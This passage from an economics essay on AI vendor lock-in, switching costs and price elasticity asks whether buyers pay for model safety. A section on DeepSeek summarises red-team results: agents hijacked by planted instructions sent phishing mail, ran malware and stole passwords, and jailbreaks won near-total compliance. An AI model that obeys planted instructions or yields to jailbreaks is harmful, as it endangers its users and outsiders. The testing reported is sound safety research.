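PitchBook sells research to investors, who like companies whose customers can't leave. The growth in spending doesn't prove that these customers are stuck, since they may just like the product. Rolfes also told Lauricella that there is always a "back and forth" between Anthropic and OpenAI, which suggests that customers can switch.

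*Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026) reports a survey of 100 senior executives at large companies, done for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Many of OpenAI's customers were still using its older models because they worked well enough, and Wang, Kahl and Xu conclude that switching costs are rising. But a company that is happy with an old model may have no reason to leave, even if switching would be easy. The survey also found that 81 per cent of the companies were using or testing at least three families of models, up from 68 per cent less than a year earlier. Andreessen Horowitz has invested in OpenAI, so it would profit if early customers stayed.

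Forrester's *2026 H1 Enterprise Software Earnings Reveal A New Vendor Power Play* attributes lock-in to workflows, the rules, permissions and agent settings that a company builds up around its AI. A company can often take its data to a new vendor, but it may have to rebuild its workflows. Forrester sells advice to buyers worried about lock-in, and its examples are mostly business-software companies, such as Salesforce and SAP, rather than model developers. Salesforce could replace the model behind its products without asking its customers, so a retailer that can't leave Salesforce is not tied to that model. A retailer with a complaint about the model's safety will probably have to take it to Salesforce.

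Executives seem unsure how locked in they are. In a poll by Zapier, which sells tools for changing models, 27 per cent said they relied completely on their AI vendor, yet 89 per cent thought they could switch within a month. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, stresses that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time. However, customers whose contracts let them leave can still find switching too expensive.

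### Discounts first, higher prices later

In Klemperer's 1987 models, introductory discounts lead to higher prices later. Farrell and Klemperer give the simplest version, which covers two periods. Suppose several equally good vendors would each spend $1 million a year to serve a bank. The vendors can't commit to next year's price, and changing vendor after the first year would cost the bank $300,000.

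In the second year, a rival will offer to do the work for $1 million. The bank would pay $1.3 million in all if it moved, so its current vendor can charge just under that and keep it. Every vendor can see this profit coming, and they compete for it by cutting the first year's price until it is gone. If *c* is the yearly cost of serving the bank and *s* is its switching cost, the prices are

*first year = c − s*

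*second year = c + s*

The bank pays $700,000 and then $1.3 million. Its total is $2 million, the same as if switching were free, and the vendor makes no profit over the two years.

Banks do something similar when they give presents to people who open accounts. The $1.6 million in free tokens that a vendor gave Pylon might also be an introductory offer, which would suggest that the vendor expected some customers to stay. Forrester says in *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* that vendors still partly subsidise AI use, and predicts that investors will end this. But if prices rise for everyone, the cause may just be the cost of computing. Better evidence of lock-in would be a vendor charging existing customers more than new ones for the same service.

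Farrell and Klemperer think real buyers usually do worse than the bank in this model. Vendors may waste their expected profits on marketing instead of passing them on as discounts, and they may stop fighting for each other's established customers. A vendor can also exploit a locked-in customer by lowering quality without lowering the price.

### When a threat to leave is empty

That last possibility is the main reason to think that lock-in weakens pressure for safety. Say an outside security audit of the model is worth $100,000 to the bank and would cost the vendor $40,000. A rival that charges the same price already provides one. If switching costs $300,000, the bank will stay with or without the audit, and a vendor that knows this can refuse to provide it.

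But the vendor can't use the bank's full switching cost both to charge more and to refuse the audit. If it already charges $1.3 million while the rival charges $1 million, the lower price would cover the bank's cost of switching, and the rival's audit would leave the bank $100,000 better off. The vendor should then pay for the audit. So a locked-in customer's safety demands are easiest to ignore when something else keeps the price down, such as a fixed-price contract or a public price list that also applies to new customers.

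The bank's best chance to bargain is before it signs, while vendors are still competing for it. Forrester advises buyers to settle terms while their use is small, because a vendor can treat the usage from an unsupervised trial as the starting point for the next contract. Its advice is about spending limits and price protection, but a buyer could ask for safety terms at the same time. Farrell and Klemperer caution that future quality can be hard to write into a contract, so a bank can require a yearly audit much more easily than it can require its vendor to be careful.

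Even a locked-in customer can take its new projects elsewhere. If Rolfes is right that $100 of business becomes $140 within a year, the extra $40 comes from work that customers could have given to another vendor without rebuilding anything. Most of the companies in the Andreessen Horowitz survey already had other models they could have used for it. A developer that depends on this growth has to care what its existing customers think, even if none of them can leave.

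### When customers stay and complain

Hirschman worried that easy exit removes the people most likely to complain, and his example of public schools shows this most clearly. The parents who care most about teaching are often the first to pay for a private school, and they are also the ones who would have gone to meetings and complained to the head teacher. Once they have left, officials may welcome having fewer complaints.

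The same thing could happen with AI models. A hospital group's security team might discover that a model reveals patient records in response to certain phrasings. If the group can switch models that afternoon, it may not bother to press for a fix, and smaller clinics will go on using the faulty model. If switching would take a year, the group has a strong reason to press for a fix, which would protect the clinics too.

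The airline study by Gans and colleagues gives this idea some support. Across 4 million tweets, worse service led to a bigger rise in complaints about airlines that ran a large share of the flights in a market. These airlines were also more likely to reply, but a reply doesn't mean that service improved. A discussant at the US Federal Trade Commission asked in *Exits, Tweets and Loyalty* (2016) whether the complaints did anything to discipline the airlines.

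Gans and colleagues' explanation also depends on passengers being able to leave. An airline with little competition earns more from each passenger, so it loses more when one leaves, and passengers complain because they expect it to listen. By the same logic, a vendor that makes $300,000 a year in profit from a bank should be willing to spend up to $30,000 to remove a 10 per cent chance of losing the bank that year. It has no such reason to spend money if it makes no profit on the bank or if the bank can't leave. Complaints should therefore work best when leaving is expensive but still possible.

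### Whether secure profits pay for safety

A vendor with locked-in customers might also be able to afford safety that nobody asks for. Suppose the bank's vendor spends $120,000 in the second year on a safeguard against biological weapons, which the bank doesn't value. If switching were free, the vendor would have to absorb the cost or lose the bank to a rival that skipped the safeguard. With a switching cost of $300,000, it can keep charging $1.3 million and still make $180,000 that year.

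But the vendor has already given away $300,000 to win the bank. A vendor that planned the safeguard from the start could afford a first-year discount of only $180,000. It would have to charge $820,000 while careless rivals charged $700,000, so it would probably never get the contract.

A longer relationship doesn't necessarily help. Farrell and Klemperer describe a market in which new vendors can always enter and offer introductory prices. In such a market, ignoring interest and assuming the bank has a 90 per cent chance of still needing the service each following year, new customers pay $730,000 and existing ones pay $1.03 million. The established vendor can't charge more, because the bank could pay $300,000 to move and get the introductory price. The vendor's margin over cost is only $30,000 a year, which is far too little to fund the $120,000 safeguard, and it needs that money to recover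 its introductory discount.

Farrell and Klemperer think that switching costs typically raise profits when a few firms dominate a market, as they do among the leading AI developers. Lock-in could therefore pay for some safety, if the developer wants to spend the money that way. Anthropic already has plenty of money. Mowshowitz calculates that it has $131 billion on hand and took in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent in the first half of 2026. Yet it won't slow down alone, and by his account it warns in its prospectus that it will lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to build better AI. Most of the $131 billion came from investors, so this is weak evidence about the effects of lock-in, but a shortage of money clearly isn't what prevents Anthropic from slowing down.

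Its profits may not be secure either. Mowshowitz puts its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, and Kahn warns that its cloud bills could reduce its margins if demand slowed. A developer with commitments this large has good reason to worry about losing customers, including those who dislike paying for safety.

### Easy switching helps whoever wants to leave

If vendors can ignore customers' threats to leave because of lock-in, easier switching should make those threats credible. The bank that wanted an audit would get one if it could switch vendors for $10,000, because its vendor would rather spend $40,000 on the audit than lose a profitable customer.

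But customers who don't care about safety can leave just as easily. Suppose a developer has 100 equal customers and is considering a safeguard that would add $50,000 to each one's yearly bill. Some customers value the safeguard at $150,000 a year and the rest at nothing. Rivals offer equally good models with and without the safeguard, at prices that also differ by $50,000. Customers leave if their gain over one year would exceed the cost of switching.

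| Cost of switching | Customers who value the safeguard | Leave if the developer adds it | Leave if the developer refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 20 | 80 | 20 |
| $10,000 | 80 | 20 | 80 |
| $75,000 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| $75,000 | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| $200,000 | 20 or 80 | 0 | 0 |

When switching costs $10,000, the developer does best to follow the majority. Easy switching forces the developer to provide the safeguard if 80 customers want it and to drop it if only 20 do. Cheaper switching gives customers' preferences more influence over the developer but doesn't change those preferences.

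If switching costs $75,000, the 20 customers who want the safeguard can get it even though the other 80 would rather not pay for it. Each of the 20 would gain $100,000 a year by moving to a vendor that has it, while each of the 80 would save only $50,000 by moving to one that doesn't. Some switching cost can therefore help a minority that strongly wants a safety measure, just as it can help a minority that strongly opposes one, such as a few law firms that couldn't accept a developer keeping their data.

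When switching costs $200,000, no customer leaves, and the developer can do as it likes. People who agree about lock-in can therefore still disagree about whether it is good for safety. Those who trust the developer think lock-in gives it room to be careful, while those who don't think it leaves customers unable to make the developer behave well.

The example assumes that some customers value the safeguard at three times its price. That is plausible for protection against leaks of their own data, but much less so for protection against biological weapons. Most businesses would be glad to let somebody else pay for the latter, so easy switching is more likely to work against such safeguards.

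## How far demand follows price: the measurements

Whether a careless rival could take a careful developer's customers depends on how strongly those customers respond to price. Since 2025, economists have tried to measure this from records of real purchases. If *ε* is the price elasticity of demand, the usual assumption is

*new tokens / old tokens = (new price / old price)^ε*

The table applies this formula to a developer that sells $10 million of tokens a month and raises its price by 10 per cent to pay for a safeguard. The first two elasticities are close to published estimates. The third is invented, to show what would happen if buyers switched to whichever developer charged the least.

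| Elasticity | Change in tokens sold | New monthly revenue |
|---|---|---|
| −0.78 | −7% | $10.2 million |
| −1.1 | −10% | $9.9 million |
| −10 | −61% | $4.2 million |

Raising the price increases revenue if the elasticity is between 0 and −1 and reduces it if demand responds more strongly. Even at −1.1, though, the developer can afford a safeguard. It loses about $95,000 in revenue but serves about a tenth fewer tokens. If computing had cost it $5.5 million a month, it would save nearly $550,000, leaving about $450,000 for the safeguard. At −10, the lost revenue would far exceed the savings on computing.

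### What customers can buy instead

An elasticity means little unless we know what customers could switch to. If every vendor raised its prices by 10 per cent, a retailer would have to pay more or use less AI. If Anthropic alone raised its prices, the retailer could move to OpenAI or DeepSeek. If one company hosting a DeepSeek model charged more, the retailer could get the same model from another host. Demand for AI as a whole should therefore respond least to price, demand for one developer's model more, and demand for one host of that model most.

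Each kind of demand matters for a different safety decision. A rule that binds every vendor raises all prices together, so the sales lost depend on demand for AI as a whole. If a developer adopts a safeguard alone, the sales it loses depend on demand for its own models. A host that adds a misuse filter to an open-weight model competes with other hosts that offer the same model without one.

### Hosts of the same model

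The most careful estimate of price sensitivity comes from Demirer and colleagues, who compared companies hosting the same open-weight model on OpenRouter. Comparing different models would understate how much high prices reduce demand, because better models tend to cost more and also attract more customers. The study used 32,539 observations, each recording how many tokens one host processed with one model on one day.

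Ignoring differences between models gives an elasticity of only −0.55, while comparing hosts of the same model gives −1.08. The preferred estimate, −1.11, also allows for lasting differences between hosts and for daily changes in each model's popularity. The paper describes this as just above one, but the standard error of 0.22 implies a 95 per cent confidence interval from about −0.7 to −1.5. A host that cut its price could therefore gain or lose revenue. Some of the response to price also comes from OpenRouter's software, which chooses the host, partly on price, for customers who let it.

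A host that charges 10 per cent more loses only about a tenth of its tokens. That is surprisingly little, because the hosts sell the same model through the same interface, and conditions in this market rarely favour undercutting more than that. One reason is that the hosts differ in other ways, including speed. In about 14 per cent of Demirer and colleagues' observations, a host ran a model more than five times as fast as its slowest competitor did. Li, He and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* that reliability, capacity and technical behaviour vary so much between hosts that customers are buying different services. The estimate also captures only quick reactions, so a company that reviews its vendors once a quarter would barely affect it.

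This method doesn't work for closed models, because nearly all their resellers charge the same price. When OpenAI cut the prices of two GPT-5.6 models on 30 July 2026, Amazon matched both cuts the same day, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock announces up to 80% lower prices for OpenAI GPT‑5.6 models* (2026).

Demirer and colleagues called their elasticities preliminary. The abstract of their 2026 version in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* still reports that open models are about 90 per cent cheaper but gives no elasticity.

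### One developer's models

A developer deciding whether to charge more for safety needs to know how customers respond to the price of its own models. In a New York University thesis, *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market*, Lisk (2026) tried to measure this with 27 weeks of data from August 2025 to February 2026. Because developers rarely change a model's price after launch, Lisk combined each developer's models into as many as three products (flagship, balanced and value), whose average prices moved more. The average elasticity was −0.78.

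That number is sensitive to how much AI OpenRouter's potential customers buy elsewhere. OpenRouter's records don't show this, so Lisk assumed that they buy as much elsewhere as on OpenRouter. Assuming half as much changes the elasticity to −1.10, and assuming one and a half times as much changes it to −1.21. At twice as much, the model breaks down and implies that people buy more when prices rise. Some of the price changes also result from customers' choices, because a product's average price falls when customers move to a cheaper model within it. Lisk used a standard statistical correction for this, but its assumptions are hard to check.

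An elasticity below one in size would also mean that developers are charging too little to maximise their current profit, since they could raise prices, earn more and serve fewer tokens. Lisk suggests that they may be keeping prices low to attract users, gather data and build lock-in. In the simplest economic model, a company that maximises its profit sets its price so that

*(price − cost) / price = 1 / |ε|*

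By this formula, a developer with a 45 per cent margin should face an elasticity of about −2.2. Either developers are holding prices down, as Lisk suggests, or these estimates understate how sensitive their customers are to price.

Lisk's stronger result is that customers switch much more readily within the closed or open group than between the two. If a closed product's price rises by 10 per cent, use of another closed product rises by about 1.3 per cent on average, while use of an open one rises by less than 0.1 per cent. Open products show the same pattern. This ratio of about 15 to 1 barely changes when Lisk assumes a somewhat smaller outside market. On these figures, a price cut by OpenAI would take far more business from Anthropic than a price cut by DeepSeek would. But Lisk chose the two groups in advance, so the analysis couldn't show whether customers are even less willing to switch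 across some other divide, such as between expensive and cheap models. The sample also leaves out much of 2026, and by July the four leading American developers' closed models had only 23 per cent of OpenRouter's traffic, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026).

### The GPT-5.6 discounts

OpenAI's discounts in the summer of 2026 were far larger than any price change in Lisk's data. GPT-5.6 came in three versions: Luna, the cheapest; Terra, in the middle; and Sol, the most powerful. OpenRouter's customers could buy Luna and Terra at half price from 27 July to 14 August, according to the company's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox*. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reports that OpenAI also cut its list prices on 30 July, by about 80 per cent for Luna, to 20 cents per million input tokens, and by 20 per cent for Terra, to $2. While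 both cuts applied, they lowered the price of Luna by about 90 per cent and the price of Terra by 60 per cent.

The price cuts and token figures in the table come from OpenRouter. The last two columns are rough calculations from those figures and ignore the smaller discount of the first three days.

| Model | Price cut | Daily tokens, compared with before | Customers' spending, compared with before | Implied elasticity |
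|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luna | 90% | 13.8 times | 1.4 times | −1.1 |
| Terra | 60% | 5.6 times | 2.2 times | −1.9 |
| Sol | None | 1.1 times | 1.1 times | – |

Customers spent more on the two discounted models, Luna and Terra, even though each token cost much less. About three quarters of the market share these models gained came from other developers, so customers were mostly responding to the prices of particular models, and the increase is only weak evidence about demand for AI as a whole.

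The discounts began only 18 days after the models' launch, and new models often gain users quickly at first. But Sol launched on the same day and hardly grew until it got its own discount on 17 August, when its use jumped too.

When the half-price offer ended, the price of Terra and Luna on OpenRouter doubled, yet their average daily use over the next six days was 38 per cent higher than during the offer. OpenRouter attributed this mostly to "a few whales", meaning very large customers. Only about 32 per cent of the 100,000 or so customers who had used the discounted models used them again in those six days. If a few customers can raise total use even when the price doubles, they may also explain part of the original jump, which is a better reason for caution.

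Elasticities measured from large discounts may overstate how many customers a modest safety charge would drive away. A 90 per cent discount makes it worthwhile for an engineer to spend an afternoon trying a new model, but many customers wouldn't bother to switch to avoid a 5 per cent charge for a safeguard.

### Comparing models of different quality

Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025), in *State of AI*, reached a very different answer using records of over 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter. They plotted each model's use against its price and found that a 10 per cent lower price went with only 0.5 to 0.7 per cent more use. If customers responded to price changes at that rate, a developer could double its price and lose 3 to 5 per cent of its sales.

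Aubakirova and colleagues plot price against usage across different models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost about 13 times as much per token as Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and processed roughly one and a half times as many tokens. A small Qwen model cost only 5 cents per million tokens and had almost no users. Customers evidently want more than a low price, but the comparison can't show what would have happened if Anthropic had raised the price of Claude. They call demand "relatively price-inelastic", which goes further than their data allow, though they also say they did not try to establish causes.

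Launches also show which models compete with each other. Fradkin found that new models gained most of their early users within a few weeks, but the source of those users varied. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, customers left Claude 3.5 Sonnet for it, while use of rivals' models barely changed. Gemini 2.0 Flash grew quickly without any visible loss to its competitors. Demirer and colleagues later saw the same pattern with xAI's Grok Code Fast 1, which was free in one popular coding app and gained a large share of OpenRouter within a week.

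These launches fit Lisk's finding that customers don't treat all models as interchangeable. But in a fast-growing market, a rival model may seem unaffected by a launch even if it would have grown faster without the launch.

### Demand for AI as a whole

None of these studies directly measures how total AI use responds to price. Demirer and colleagues argue that the short-run elasticity must be well below one in size, because their estimate for hosts includes customers who only switched hosts. If the elasticity were −0.5, a rule that raised every vendor's price by 10 per cent would reduce total use by about 5 per cent. They think the response could be larger over several years, since companies need time to find new uses for cheaper AI.

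An elasticity calculated from the industry's growth is unreliable because the calculation treats all of that growth as a response to price. Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) reports figures from a service that, like OpenRouter, connects software to many models. In July 2026 its customers paid 13.6 per cent less per token than in June but spent 37 per cent more in total, so they must have used about 59 per cent more tokens. The formula then gives an elasticity of about −3. But AI use was growing rapidly anyway, and the average price fell partly because customers chose cheaper models.

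### The extra cost of closed models

The largest price difference in this market is between closed and open-weight models. In Demirer and colleagues' comparison of 152 models, open models cost 87 per cent less than closed ones with the same benchmark scores. Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, weighted prices by usage and found a gap of 84 per cent, which means closed models cost about six times as much. In July 2026 an OpenRouter analyst said that Chinese open models were 60 to 90 per cent cheaper than the top models from Anthropic and OpenAI (Quartz, 2026).

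Nagle and Yue found that closed models processed 80 per cent of the tokens in their OpenRouter data and brought in more than 95 per cent of the revenue, although they did only about 10 per cent better on benchmarks and open models usually caught up within three to six months. Some customers used closed models that cost more and scored lower than an available open model.

Nagle and Yue calculated that if all those customers had switched to the better open model, average prices would have fallen by more than 70 per cent, and customers across the whole market would have saved about $24.8 billion in 2025. They scaled up that total from a service with less than 1 per cent of the market, left out the cost of switching, and assumed that benchmarks measure what customers need. Fradkin noticed that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was more popular than Gemini 2.5 Pro in the spring of 2025, although Claude cost more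 than twice as much per input token and scored lower on a coding test. Programmers may have found that Claude worked better for them.

### How many models companies use

Fradkin's evidence of multi-homing (using several vendors' models at once) comes from four apps, two for programming and two for chatting with fictional characters. Each app sent requests to several developers' models, but its many users could each be loyal to a different one.

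Demirer and colleagues tracked individual companies through the records of Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Between mid-2023 and mid-2025, the share of companies using more than one model in a month rose from about 25 per cent to nearly 50 per cent. Most of those companies still did more than 90 per cent of their work with a single model, which Demirer and colleagues interpret as experimentation.

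These figures count models, not vendors. Nearly all the popular models on Azure came from OpenAI in those years, so a bank that used two OpenAI models counts as using several models even though it had one vendor. A bank that used one OpenAI model on Azure and bought Claude directly from Anthropic would count as using only one model.

*The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026) cites survey figures showing that 11 per cent of corporate teams had changed model provider in the past year, while 66 per cent had upgraded to a newer model from an existing vendor. It concludes that companies tend to add vendors instead of replacing them. Many of the companies that told Andreessen Horowitz they were using or testing at least three model families may therefore still rely mainly on one.

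Individual users seem less likely to stay with a model. Aubakirova and colleagues found that most groups of new users soon drifted away. Even in the unusually loyal group that started using Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025, only about 40 per cent still used it five months later. Some of the others may have moved to a newer Claude model, in which case Anthropic kept them as customers.

### Who uses OpenRouter

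The published elasticity estimates all come from OpenRouter data. According to *AI Premium*, OpenRouter handles only about 2 per cent of the tokens used worldwide each month.

OpenRouter's customers are also unusual. They are mostly app developers, many at startups, who chose a service whose main attraction is easy switching between models. Programming made up nearly half of recent use in Demirer and colleagues' data, and role-play about 15 per cent. A hospital group that has already committed to spending money with Amazon would probably buy its models there and not appear in the data. A startup that settles on one model can avoid OpenRouter's 5.5 per cent fee by buying directly from the model's developer. The customers who remain are likely to be those still shopping around, so OpenRouter's data probably exaggerate how readily large companies respond to price.

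The Azure records cover more established companies and follow each one separately. Such companies can switch models quickly. When OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, the share of Azure's customers using the two most popular older models fell steeply. But those customers were switching within one cloud, mostly between models from the same developer, which is much easier than moving to a rival. Demirer and colleagues also didn't estimate elasticities from the Azure data, so their work doesn't show how a bank or a hospital would respond to a price rise.

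### Why the closed premium is not a safety premium

Nagle and Yue list explanations other than safety for the extra money that customers pay for closed models, including switching costs, trust in familiar brands and reluctance to use foreign models, and say that they can't separate them. In an MIT Sloan article, Nagle adds that companies may find it easier to settle concerns about reliability, regulation and security with a closed model. Some of these concerns are about the buyer's own safety, so part of the premium may pay for that. But nobody can tell from these prices how large that part is, and none of the explanations involves protecting anyone other than the buyer and seller.

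The premium also compares closed models with open ones, but a developer deciding whether to spend more on safety needs to know whether customers prefer the safer of two closed models. xAI was one of the three largest providers in Lisk's sample, although it was the developer whose models had not improved in the misbehaviour tests that Rinehart described. This shows that a developer could win a large share of OpenRouter's traffic without a strong safety record. It doesn't prove that customers were indifferent to safety, because low prices and free offers helped xAI.

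More sales records of the same kind wouldn't settle the question. *Prediction-Assisted Pricing and Admission for LLM APIs with Stochastic Token Consumption* (2026) explains that past records rarely show the effect of a price, because sellers choose their prices and products based on what they think customers value. It recommends varying prices at random, within a safe range, for at least one period. Researchers must also record which offers each customer saw, since a customer who never saw the more expensive option hasn't rejected it.

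A cloud marketplace could use this method to measure a safety premium. It would take two equally capable closed models, A and B, of which A did better on independent safety tests. It would vary their prices at random and show the test results to a random half of customers. Researchers could then estimate

*ln(tokens of A / tokens of B) = q − b × ln(price of A / price of B) + s × L*

where *L* is 1 for customers who saw the safety results and 0 for the rest. The number *q* captures everything else that customers like about A, *b* measures how strongly they respond to the price difference, and *s* measures the effect of the safety results. The safety premium is

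*e^(s/b) − 1*

For example, if *b* were 2 and *s* were 0.1, raising A's price by about 5 per cent would cancel the effect of seeing the results on customers' choices.

The marketplace would need to test different kinds of safety separately. It could show some customers how often each model leaked confidential data and others how well each model resisted requests for help with biological weapons. If only the leak results changed what customers bought, a developer could charge more to cover the cost of preventing leaks but would have to fund biological safeguards some other way.

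## What DeepSeek's price shock and the 2026 cost cuts did to buyers' choices

On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that works through a problem step by step before it answers. DeepSeek charged 55 cents per million input tokens and $2.19 per million output tokens, while OpenAI charged $15 and $60 for its closest equivalent, o1. An hour of coding that used 50,000 input tokens and 15,000 output tokens would have cost $1.65 with o1 and 6 cents with R1. Researchers soon found that R1 was much easier to misuse, which makes the episode a rough test of whether businesses will accept a less safe model to save money.

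Investors reacted first. The chipmaker Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion of its market value on 27 January because DeepSeek's R1, a cheap Chinese model, led investors to think that AI might need fewer chips. By 30 January Microsoft and Amazon were offering R1 on their clouds, so American customers could try it without sending data to China.

DeepSeek's effect on its rivals' prices is harder to determine. On 31 January OpenAI released o3-mini at $1.10 per million input tokens and $4.40 per million output tokens, 93 per cent less than o1, but it had announced the model in December. In June it cut the price of the larger o3 by 80 per cent. Anthropic kept its main model, Claude Sonnet, at $3 and $15 all year.

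Anthropic's share of business spending grew despite cheaper rivals, which suggests that price did not decide everything. Anthropic came first in Menlo Ventures' mid-2025 survey of business buyers, according to BigDATAwire, and 23 per cent of the teams surveyed had neither changed provider nor upgraded to a newer model in the past year. Menlo Ventures' *The State of Enterprise AI* (2026) puts Anthropic's share of business spending on APIs at 55 per cent, up from 40 per cent a year earlier. Menlo has invested in Anthropic, but similar evidence comes from Ramp, which issues company payment cards and can see what its customers buy. Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* (2026) reports that 42.4 per cent of American businesses paid Anthropic in June 2026 and 39.5 per cent paid OpenAI.

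### Uptake and the safety tests

Buyers had an early warning about R1. Within two weeks of its release, researchers at Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania tried to jailbreak it with 50 harmful prompts, and it blocked none of them. An early version of o1 blocked about three quarters.

A fuller test came in September 2025 from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government office that evaluates AI models. It compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (2025) reports two large gaps:

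- **Hijacking.** Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to obey malicious instructions planted in their work. In simulations, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole passwords.
- **Jailbreaking.** The same DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests when the testers used a common jailbreak. The American models complied with 8 per cent.

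Hijacking mainly threatens the buyer, while jailbreaking mainly threatens other people.

CAISI also found that downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen by nearly 1,000 per cent since January. This doesn't prove that businesses had ignored the danger, because the downloads came before CAISI published its tests, and a model that is free to download may never be used. Much of the use was also role-play, in which hijacking hardly matters because the user has no company passwords at stake. The venture capitalist Tunguz, drawing on OpenRouter's data for November 2025, puts role-play at 80 per cent of DeepSeek's traffic and programming at 5 per cent.

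Over the same year, DeepSeek's share of open-model use on OpenRouter fell from nearly 80 per cent to 40 per cent. Tunguz attributes the fall to the growth of Alibaba's Qwen and other Chinese models. Customers had more cheap models to choose from, and nothing suggests that they picked the newer ones for being safer.

CAISI found that one American model did similar work to DeepSeek's best for 35 per cent less on average, so by September 2025 some DeepSeek customers may have been paying more for a less secure model. CAISI is part of the US government, which has a stake in that conclusion, and the commerce secretary used the evaluation to call relying on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". But a political motive can't easily explain a gap as wide as 94 per cent to 8 per cent, and Cisco's much smaller test points the same way.

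Even a buyer who believed every figure might reasonably have chosen the less secure model. Suppose a company spends $100,000 a year running its agents on a closed model, and an open one would cost 87 per cent less, the average per-token gap that Vaughan-Nichols (2026) calculates from Vercel's data in *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead*. Suppose also that the chance of a costly hijacking is 0.1 per cent a year with the closed model and, using CAISI's ratio, 1.2 per cent with the open one. Switching would save $87,000 a year and add 1.1 percentage points of risk, so the open model would have the lower expected cost unless a hijacking would cost the company more than about $7.9 million.

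### What hosting in the West removes

Many businesses that use Chinese models never deal with the Chinese developer. They download the model and run it themselves, or pay an American host to run it. The data-centre owner Digital Realty built an internal chat system on open-weight models and keeps some company data on private servers, according to 机器之心's *OpenAI们被嫌死贵，美国大厂转向开源模型，中国成最大赢家* (2026), a Chinese account of *Financial Times* reporting. 观察者网's *美国企业开源模型账单，89%付给中国AI* (2026) describes how Cursor trained its own coding model from a Chinese one with help from Fireworks, an American host.

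This deals with some of the risks:

| Risk | Who bears it | Does Western hosting remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and files reach a company in China | The buyer | Yes |
| An agent obeys instructions hidden in an email | The buyer, and sometimes outsiders | No |
| Answers repeat misleading Chinese government claims | The buyer and its users | No |
| A stranger gets help with an attack | Outsiders | No |

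The last three come from the model itself, which is the same whether it runs in Virginia or Hangzhou. A host can add a filter, and a buyer can train the model further. But only 10 per cent of AI developers did this training in 2026, according to 观察者网's report on Menlo's survey, and they presumably wanted better work on their own tasks. A host's filter protects outsiders only from that host's customers, because an attacker can use another host or download the model.

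Hosting in the West also weakens customers' influence over the developer. A company that runs a downloaded copy of R1 pays DeepSeek nothing, so DeepSeek loses no revenue if that company stops using the model. Fortune, citing The Information, reports that DeepSeek's revenue for the first seven months of 2026 was only about $70.7 million. Its API business kept 82.9 per cent of its sales after running costs. A misuse filter that raised those costs by a tenth would take less than 2 per cent of API sales, which suggests that DeepSeek could afford better safeguards on its own service, although the company as a whole made a loss.

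Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, may become more exposed to pressure from its Western customers. In August 2026 it was negotiating with Microsoft, Amazon and Google for up to 30 per cent of what they earned from hosting Kimi K3, according to Fortune. A deal would let the three companies ask for safety improvements and withhold money if Moonshot didn't make them.

### V4 and DeepSeek's Chinese rivals

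DeepSeek's next big rise came with V4 in the spring of 2026. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) puts the larger version about eight months behind the best American models, although DeepSeek's own benchmarks had suggested about two. V4 Pro cost $1.74 per million input tokens and $3.48 per million output tokens, more than R1. CAISI compared it with GPT-5.4 mini, the only American model of similar ability and price, and found V4 Pro cheaper on five of seven benchmarks. Its cost ranged from 53 per cent less than GPT-5.4 mini's to 41 per cent more.

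This time CAISI published results on capability and cost but none on hijacking or jailbreaking, so buyers could not use them to judge whether V4 was safer than R1. On 11 May, *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) reported that V4 Pro's safeguards against misuse failed almost completely under attack, and that nobody can repair copies already released.

DeepSeek's share of tokens on Vercel's gateway then rose from under 1 per cent in April to 22.6 per cent in June and about a quarter in July, according to Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026) and its report for the following month. Vercel found that most of the share Google lost went to DeepSeek, mainly in consumer-facing work such as personal assistants. The warning evidently didn't stop this growth. It may have slowed adoption, but few purchasing managers are likely to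 have read it, and most of the growth came from V4 Flash, a smaller and cheaper model than the one Struppek and colleagues tested.

DeepSeek has not regained its old dominance among open models. Tunguz reports that MiniMax and Kimi overtook it on OpenRouter in late 2025 and early 2026, and that later releases from Xiaomi, Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek itself changed the order again. In July 2026 the five most used models on OpenRouter were all Chinese, with Xiaomi's MiMo V2.5 first and DeepSeek's model second, according to Minevich (2026), in *The AI 'death zone' is here*.

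In the Menlo survey that 观察者网 describes, large American companies put 61 per cent of their spending on open models into Kimi, 15 per cent into DeepSeek and 11 per cent into GLM, made by the Chinese developer Z.ai. Meta's Llama, the leading Western model, received 7 per cent.

### From heavy use to thrift

In the spring of 2026, many technology executives treated a large AI bill as a sign of ambition, a fashion known as "tokenmaxxing". Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said something was wrong if an engineer paid $500,000 a year wasn't using $250,000 in tokens. By July, companies were facing the resulting bills. Jue Wang of the consultancy Bain told the Associated Press that her clients' token costs had been doubling almost every other month (O'Brien, 2026, *Workplaces look for cheaper AI as ‘tokenmaxxing’ fades as a corporate fad*). She gave the example of a company with 20,000 developers,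 each using $200 of tokens a month, an unplanned expense of $4 million a month.

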